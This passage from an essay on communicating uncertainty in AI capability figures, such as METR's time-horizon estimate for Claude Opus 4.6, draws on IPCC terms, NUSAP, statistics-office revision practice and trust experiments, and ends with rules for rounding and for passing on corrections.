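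Leaving out the interval would be worse, since readers would then tend to treat 47.3% as exact. Evaluators should instead say what the interval covers. Few people would mistake "plus or minus 5 points from repeated runs of the same 33 questions" for a measure of the system's general ability.

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that STREAM judges only the reporting, so a badly flawed evaluation can earn full marks. Repeating the test is a better protection. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that independent organisations run every benchmark that appears in a model release. None of these organisations would depend on any one funder or give AI companies board seats. This would be expensive, but it would address wrong numbers as well as badly described ones.

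### A minimum list of fields

The list below is much shorter than STREAM and would suit all three kinds of headline number. The examples come from METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| What the number measures | Length of task, in skilled human working time, at which predicted success is 50%; mostly software tasks |
| Value, marked "at least" or "at most" if it is a limit | About 12 hours |
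| Uncertainty, and what it covers | 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours; covers the choice of tasks and attempts, but not errors in the human times |
| Exact model, and whether it is the released version | Claude Opus 4.6, with the release version confirmed or marked "unknown" |
| Test version and size | Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks |
| Conditions | Scaffold, tools and limits; six to eight attempts per task |
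| Who produced the number, and their ties to the developer and the test | METR, a nonprofit that created the test, with any funding or access from the developer |
| Known exposure to the test | Descriptions and solutions of 34 tasks are public |
| Date and status | Corrected 3 March 2026; replaces 14.5 hours, published 20 February |
| Where to find the method and data | METR's results page, data file and code |

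For training compute, the conditions are the training stages included in the total, and the method field should show whether the developer measured the figure or someone else estimated it. A producer that doesn't know an entry should write "unknown", because a blank could also mean that the question didn't apply or that nobody asked it.

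## How reports and articles can carry uncertainty to readers

A reporter who has only one sentence can't include ten fields, even if METR or OpenAI has filled them all in. Officials, journalists and people who write summaries have to choose what to keep, and many worry that readers will stop trusting a number given with a range. Climate scientists, environmental agencies and statistics offices have worked on this problem for decades, and psychologists have tested some of their wordings on thousands of people.

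### The IPCC's fixed terms

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, relies on hundreds of authors, and each of them might mean something different by "likely". The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) therefore gives each likelihood term a fixed range of probabilities:

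| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, describes how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. These levels aren't probabilities, so "high confidence" doesn't mean an 80% chance. Authors must also write a "traceable account" of the evidence and judgement behind each key finding, which records where the expert opinion came from.

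In these terms, an official could write that Claude Opus 4.6 can do longer software tasks than GPT-4 (very high confidence), and that its 50% time horizon is about 12 hours (medium confidence). METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours wouldn't by itself justify calling a horizon in that range "very likely", because it leaves out errors in the human times. The official would also have to allow that human time may be a poor measure of difficulty for AI. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate such structural uncertainty.

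Fixed terms help only readers who know the table that defines them, and people who quote a sentence usually omit the table. The definitions also differ from ordinary English. An outcome with a 97% chance is formally "likely" as well as "very likely", but someone who hears only "likely" will probably imagine a much lower chance.

The guidance also cites evidence that people interpret these terms differently depending on how serious the outcome seems, so "unlikely" may suggest one probability for a delayed product and another for a cyberattack. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) cites a large body of research in which people differed considerably over what "likely" and "unlikely" mean. Numbers don't remove the problem entirely. In another study the paper cites, people's beliefs about climate change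 or US gun laws influenced how they interpreted a numerical range on those subjects.

The guidance recommends giving an explicit probability range, such as 90–95%, when authors have enough information, which is good advice for AI reports too. The International AI Safety Report used "reliably" for a success rate of about 80%, when "four times in five" would have been only a few words longer.

### NUSAP, a notation that grades the evidence

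Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, who study how governments use science, devised NUSAP, a notation for numbers that matter to policy but come from uneven evidence. The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. PBL's *Toolcatalogus*, a guide from the Dutch environmental assessment agency, explains that the last three deal with different kinds of uncertainty. Spread is the statistical error. Assessment is an expert's judgement of the figure's reliability. Pedigree is an evaluation of how the number was produced, which reveals weaknesses that error bars can't show.

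Assessors usually score pedigree from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong) on several criteria. METR's figure for Opus 4.6 might look like this:

| Part | Entry for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 12 |
| Unit | Hours of skilled human work, for tasks at which predicted success is 50% |
| Spread | 5.3 to 66 hours (95% confidence interval) |
| Assessment | Good as an order of magnitude, poor as an exact value; direction of any remaining error unclear |
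| Pedigree: closeness to what people want to know | 2: self-contained, mostly software tasks with automatic scoring |
| Pedigree: data | 2: 228 tasks, but few long ones, and expert estimates for 29% of the human times |
| Pedigree: method | 3: open code and a standard kind of curve, with one corrected mistake |
| Pedigree: validation | 1: outsiders have reanalysed the data, but few have compared the result with real work |

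Another assessor could reasonably score any criterion a point higher or lower, so averaging the scores to "2.0 out of 4" would be false precision too. The reasons next to the scores are more useful. METR's own *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) supports a middling score for the first criterion, calling human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for a model.

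Pedigree matters because two figures can have the same spread and deserve very different amounts of trust. Suppose a team repeated METR's calculation but let a chatbot guess all the human times. If the guesses happened to match METR's times, the numeral and unit would be the same, and so would the spread, because the method treats the human times as exact. Readers could learn that the times were guesses only from the pedigree.

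PBL says NUSAP can express shades of meaning concisely in a way that statistical methods alone can't. That may be true for trained readers, but a newspaper would have to explain any pedigree scores it printed. The notation suits an appendix to a government report, where an official can check why one figure deserves more weight than another. A journalist can use the five parts as a checklist and publish the numeral, unit and spread.

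### First estimates and revisions

Statistics offices publish many economic figures before all the data have arrived, then revise them on a schedule. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis normally issues an "advance" estimate of economic growth about a month after each quarter, followed by second and third estimates and later annual revisions. A reporter who writes "advance estimate" tells readers that the number will probably change.

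The European Statistics Code of Practice asks offices to follow a standard, open procedure for revisions, announce major changes of method beforehand, and publicise any errors they correct. It treats revisions, which bring in new data or a better method, differently from corrections, which fix mistakes. METR made a revision in January 2026, after enlarging its task set, and a correction in March, when it changed its Opus 4.6 estimate. A reader who mistakes revisions for corrections may conclude that METR keeps getting things wrong.

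METR could label every new result a "first estimate" for a month or two. It couldn't have announced its March correction in advance, but it replaced the 14.5-hour figure after only 11 days, so articles from those days would have carried the label.

The label might not reduce trust in METR. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which telling readers that an estimate of British GDP was likely to be revised had no effect on their trust in its source. That is only one experiment, though, and people may be more used to revisions in GDP than in AI test results.

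### What a range does to trust

Van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments in Britain, with 5,780 participants in total, to test whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw no range but read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

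On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 for the estimate alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence about uncertainty. Chance could explain the small drop with the range but not the large one with the sentence. Unlike the range, the sentence also slightly lowered trust in the people who wrote the report.

The third experiment, with 1,200 participants, compared eight versions of a news item reporting that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" after the estimate hardly changed trust in the number. Giving the range without the estimate lowered trust by about half a point, and so did writing "±99,000". The first result is encouraging for AI figures because the upper end of the range was almost 13 times the lower end, about the same ratio as in METR's range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

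The fourth experiment used a more divisive subject, migration from the EU, and a nationally representative sample of 1,050 people. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. This time neither the range nor the "±" clearly lowered trust in the number, but the sentence about uncertainty lowered it from 3.9 to 3.3. People with negative views of immigration trusted the number less overall, but stating the uncertainty affected them the same way as everyone else.

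Pooling the first four experiments gives the effects below. They are in standard deviations, the usual way to compare results from different scales. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Effect on | Estimate with a range | Sentence saying the number is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

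In October 2019, for the fifth experiment, the BBC News website showed its readers different versions of a real article about unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Those who saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was slightly less certain than those who saw a plain 3.9%, but trusted it and its producers just as much. These readers chose to take part and already had a high opinion of the statisticians, so the result may not apply to a more suspicious audience.

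Kerr and colleagues found much the same pattern in 12 countries. In early 2020, 10,519 people read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. A second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, had similar results for forecasts of deaths. This matters for AI because many of its headline numbers end up in forecasts. However, Kerr and colleagues cite another experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than those who saw a single number.

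A little less trust in an uncertain number is reasonable, as van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge. But a vague sentence lowers trust without telling readers how far off the number could be. The researchers recommend a point estimate followed by a range. For example, "about 12 hours (5 to 66)" gives readers a figure to remember and shows how rough it is.

Adding a single hedging word to a number, as in "an estimated 116,000" or "around 101,000", made almost no difference to how certain readers considered it. On this evidence, the "roughly" in Senator Sanders's "roughly every 7 months" probably conveyed very little of the uncertainty to his audience.

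In the second experiment, with 877 participants, halving or doubling the range around the unemployment figure also made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was. The three ranges were 68%, 95% and 99.99% intervals for the same estimate, so they all described the same amount of uncertainty. The participants couldn't have known this, because the text presented the ends of each range as a "minimum" and "maximum". Writers should state the level of an interval, such as 95%, and avoid calling its ends a minimum and maximum, since the true value can lie outside them.

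Writers could also help readers by saying whether a range is wide for its subject. For a time horizon, they could say that the upper end is 12 times the lower end.

The experiments cover only part of the problem with AI figures. They tested uncertainty about a number's size, but time-horizon figures mislead mostly because their definition gets lost. The experiments also measured trust, not whether people kept the range when they repeated the number.

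### Manski's case against "incredible certitude"

The economist Charles Manski thinks researchers who advise governments routinely claim more certainty than their evidence allows. He calls this "incredible certitude", using "incredible" to mean "not believable". *Policy analysis with incredible certitude* (Manski, 2011) names six forms of it, and several are easy to find in discussions of AI. "Conventional certitude" is a figure that people generally accept as true but that may not be, such as the seven-month doubling time. "Wishful extrapolation" would include applying METR's software results to every kind of office work. "Media overreach" would include reporting that a model "can reliably complete" tasks that it is likely to fail half the time.

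Charles Manski's main concern is how false certainty affects decisions. *The lure of incredible certitude* (2018) argues that policymakers who believe a prediction is accurate won't see the value of further research. They may also overlook strategies that suit an uncertain future, such as diversifying or waiting for more information. For example, a government that sees only the projection of eight-day tasks by 2030 will prepare for that, but if it also sees the projection of 34 working weeks, it has a reason to pay for better measurements and choose plans it can change.

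In a 2018 working paper, Manski explains that he would rather have analysts publish bounds, which show how much of a strong conclusion comes from strong assumptions. Opus 4.6's interval is 5.3 to 66 hours, assuming METR's human times are exact. Without that assumption, the interval must be wider.

According to a column by Mark Buchanan, Manski thinks the real motive for giving exact figures is that strong claims attract attention. Some people defend exact figures by saying that the public dislikes uncertainty and makes better decisions without it. Manski considers this psychologically naive, because people deal with uncertainty in many different ways. Habit probably contributes as well. *Advice for the government on communicating uncertainty* (2022), a blog post by a speaker at a meeting of the US president's science advisers, attributes the practice to custom and the belief that readers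 expect a single number.

### When one number is enough

Single numbers are easier to use, which is a better argument for them than the public's supposed dislike of uncertainty. A manager setting a budget or a forecaster beginning a calculation needs a starting point, and "between 5 and 66 hours" is an awkward one. A simple figure or chart can also alert people to a problem when a careful table would not. Nguyen and Fithian mention a comparison between METR's chart and the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that made climate change visible to the public. But they point out that the Keeling Curve shows direct measurements of a physical quantity, while METR's chart shows statistical estimates.

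Caveats can also give people an excuse to dismiss sound evidence. A National Academies text on communicating science describes how the tobacco industry argued that the health effects of smoking were uncertain. In *Communicating Uncertainty*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff writes that expert knowledge can do harm if it creates unwarranted confidence, or if experts hedge so much that other people's overstated claims displace it.

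A range is harder to dismiss than a vague warning because it shows what the evidence rules out. The low end of METR's range of 5 to 66 hours is 5.3 hours, about 80 times its estimate of four minutes for GPT-4, so the width of the range doesn't mean that METR knows nothing. A writer who expects an unfriendly reader can put that comparison right after the range.

A trend can also be well established when the individual points on it are uncertain. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), says that whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds hardly changes the long-run slope, and a rough calculation with Opus 4.6 supports him. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had an estimated horizon of about two seconds, and Opus 4.6 came out seven years later. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 5.3 hours, horizons doubled every 6.4 months on average. If it was 66 hours, they doubled every 5 months. A twelvefold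 range in Opus 4.6's horizon therefore changes the doubling time by about six weeks.

The trend is much less certain over short periods. The LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* notes that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. The overlap somewhat exaggerates the problem, because comparisons between models are more certain than their separate intervals suggest. But Kwa also relays a colleague's warning that most of METR's longer tasks have no timed human attempts. If METR's estimates for those tasks are all too high or too low, METR could be wrong about how much progress sped up in 2025.

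A writer can check whether one number is enough by testing the reader's decision at both ends of the range. An official deciding whether METR needs longer tasks would reach the same answer at 5 hours as at 66, so "about 12 hours" is enough. An official who wants to know when AI will manage a 40-hour task needs the range, because Opus 4.6 was already past that point if the figure was 66 hours, but almost three doublings short if it was 5.3 hours, or about a year at one doubling every four months.

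Manski is right that forecasts, thresholds and close comparisons need ranges, because the answer often changes within the range, but single numbers are adequate for long trends and large differences, as their defenders argue. Northwestern University (2026) reports that Manski sees "incredible certitude", his term for unwarranted certainty, in both camps of the climate debate and recommends treating climate policy like insurance against disaster. People insure their houses without knowing whether they will burn down, and uncertainty about AI is likewise no reason to do nothing.

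### Rewriting a headline about Opus 4.6

One headline from February 2026 credited Claude Opus 4.6 with "14.5 Hours Autonomous Coding at 50% Success". The figure is out of date, the range is missing, and "autonomous" turns human working time into the AI's. One sentence can fix all of this:

> METR estimated in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 would succeed half the time on software tasks that take skilled people about 12 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 66 hours).

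"Half the time" keeps readers from assuming that the model succeeds reliably, and "take skilled people" makes clear that the hours are human working time. The date matters more now that METR has changed its tasks. The sentence still leaves out the scaffold and the errors in the human times, so an online article should link to METR's page. A writer with room for another sentence could add that METR's first estimate, in February, was 14.5 hours.

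That sentence is too long for a headline. A headline could leave out the number and read "AI can do some software tasks that take people hours", which is true at both ends of the range and would still have been true after the March correction.

### A rule for rounding

In most cases, a reported number should have no digits in a smaller place than the first digit of its margin of error. A score of 80.2% with a margin of 3.5 points becomes 80%, because the margin's first digit is in whole points. When the two sides of a range are unequal, the shorter side counts as the margin. For Opus 4.6's estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes, the shorter side is the lower one, at 6.7 hours, so the estimate becomes 12 hours.

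| Figure at the source | Uncertainty | Figure to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 80.2% on 500 questions | ±3.5 points | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 153.99 on Epoch AI's older index | 151.54 to 158.38 | 154 (151 to 159) |
| Opus 4.6, 11 hours 59 minutes | 5.3 to 66 hours | about 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| DeepSeek-V3, $5.576 million | $2.8 million to $11.2 million, if a chip-hour costs $1 to $4 | about $6 million for the final training run |
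| Mythos Preview, 17.4 hours in a data file | METR trusts nothing above 16 hours | at least 16 hours |

Writers who round a range should round its ends outwards, as in the second row, so that the range never looks narrower than it is. They also have to keep "at least", because it is part of the number.

Writers should also round only at the end of a calculation, or the rounding error will carry into later results, as it does when people work out yearly growth from METR's rounded "seven months". The full digits belong in a data file for people who want to reproduce the calculation.

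### Passing on a correction

A writer who uses a capability number can follow the same steps whether the text is a news story, a briefing or a long report:

1. Open the original source before publishing, look for a log of changes, and record the version and the date of the check.
2. Print that date with the number, as in "METR's estimate as of 3 March 2026".
3. Check the source again before reusing the number. For a document that stays in use, such as a government report, set a date for the next check.
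4. If the number has changed, replace it everywhere, including in summaries, charts and headlines, and recalculate anything that depends on it.
5. Add a visible note with the old figure, the new figure, the date and the reason, and say whether the change was a revision or a correction.
6. Tell the people who are known to have copied the figure, starting with those whose readers make decisions with it.

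The fourth step also covers the argument that relies on the number. Ethan Mollick corrected his label for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left his essay's claim about the benefits of scale almost unchanged, even though the claim had lost one of its main examples.

An old figure can also influence the people who replace it. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that estimates can stay too close to earlier versions, and suggest that experts write down their own judgements before a group discussion. An editor can similarly ask a colleague who hasn't seen the old text to read the new figure and say what it supports.

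Some corrections deserve more effort than others. The move from 14.5 to 12 hours was small compared with the interval, so a note on the page would do for most articles. If a revised compute estimate moves a model from above a legal threshold to below it, the correction can change which rules a reader thinks apply, so the writer should contact anyone known to have relied on the first figure, even if the article is old.
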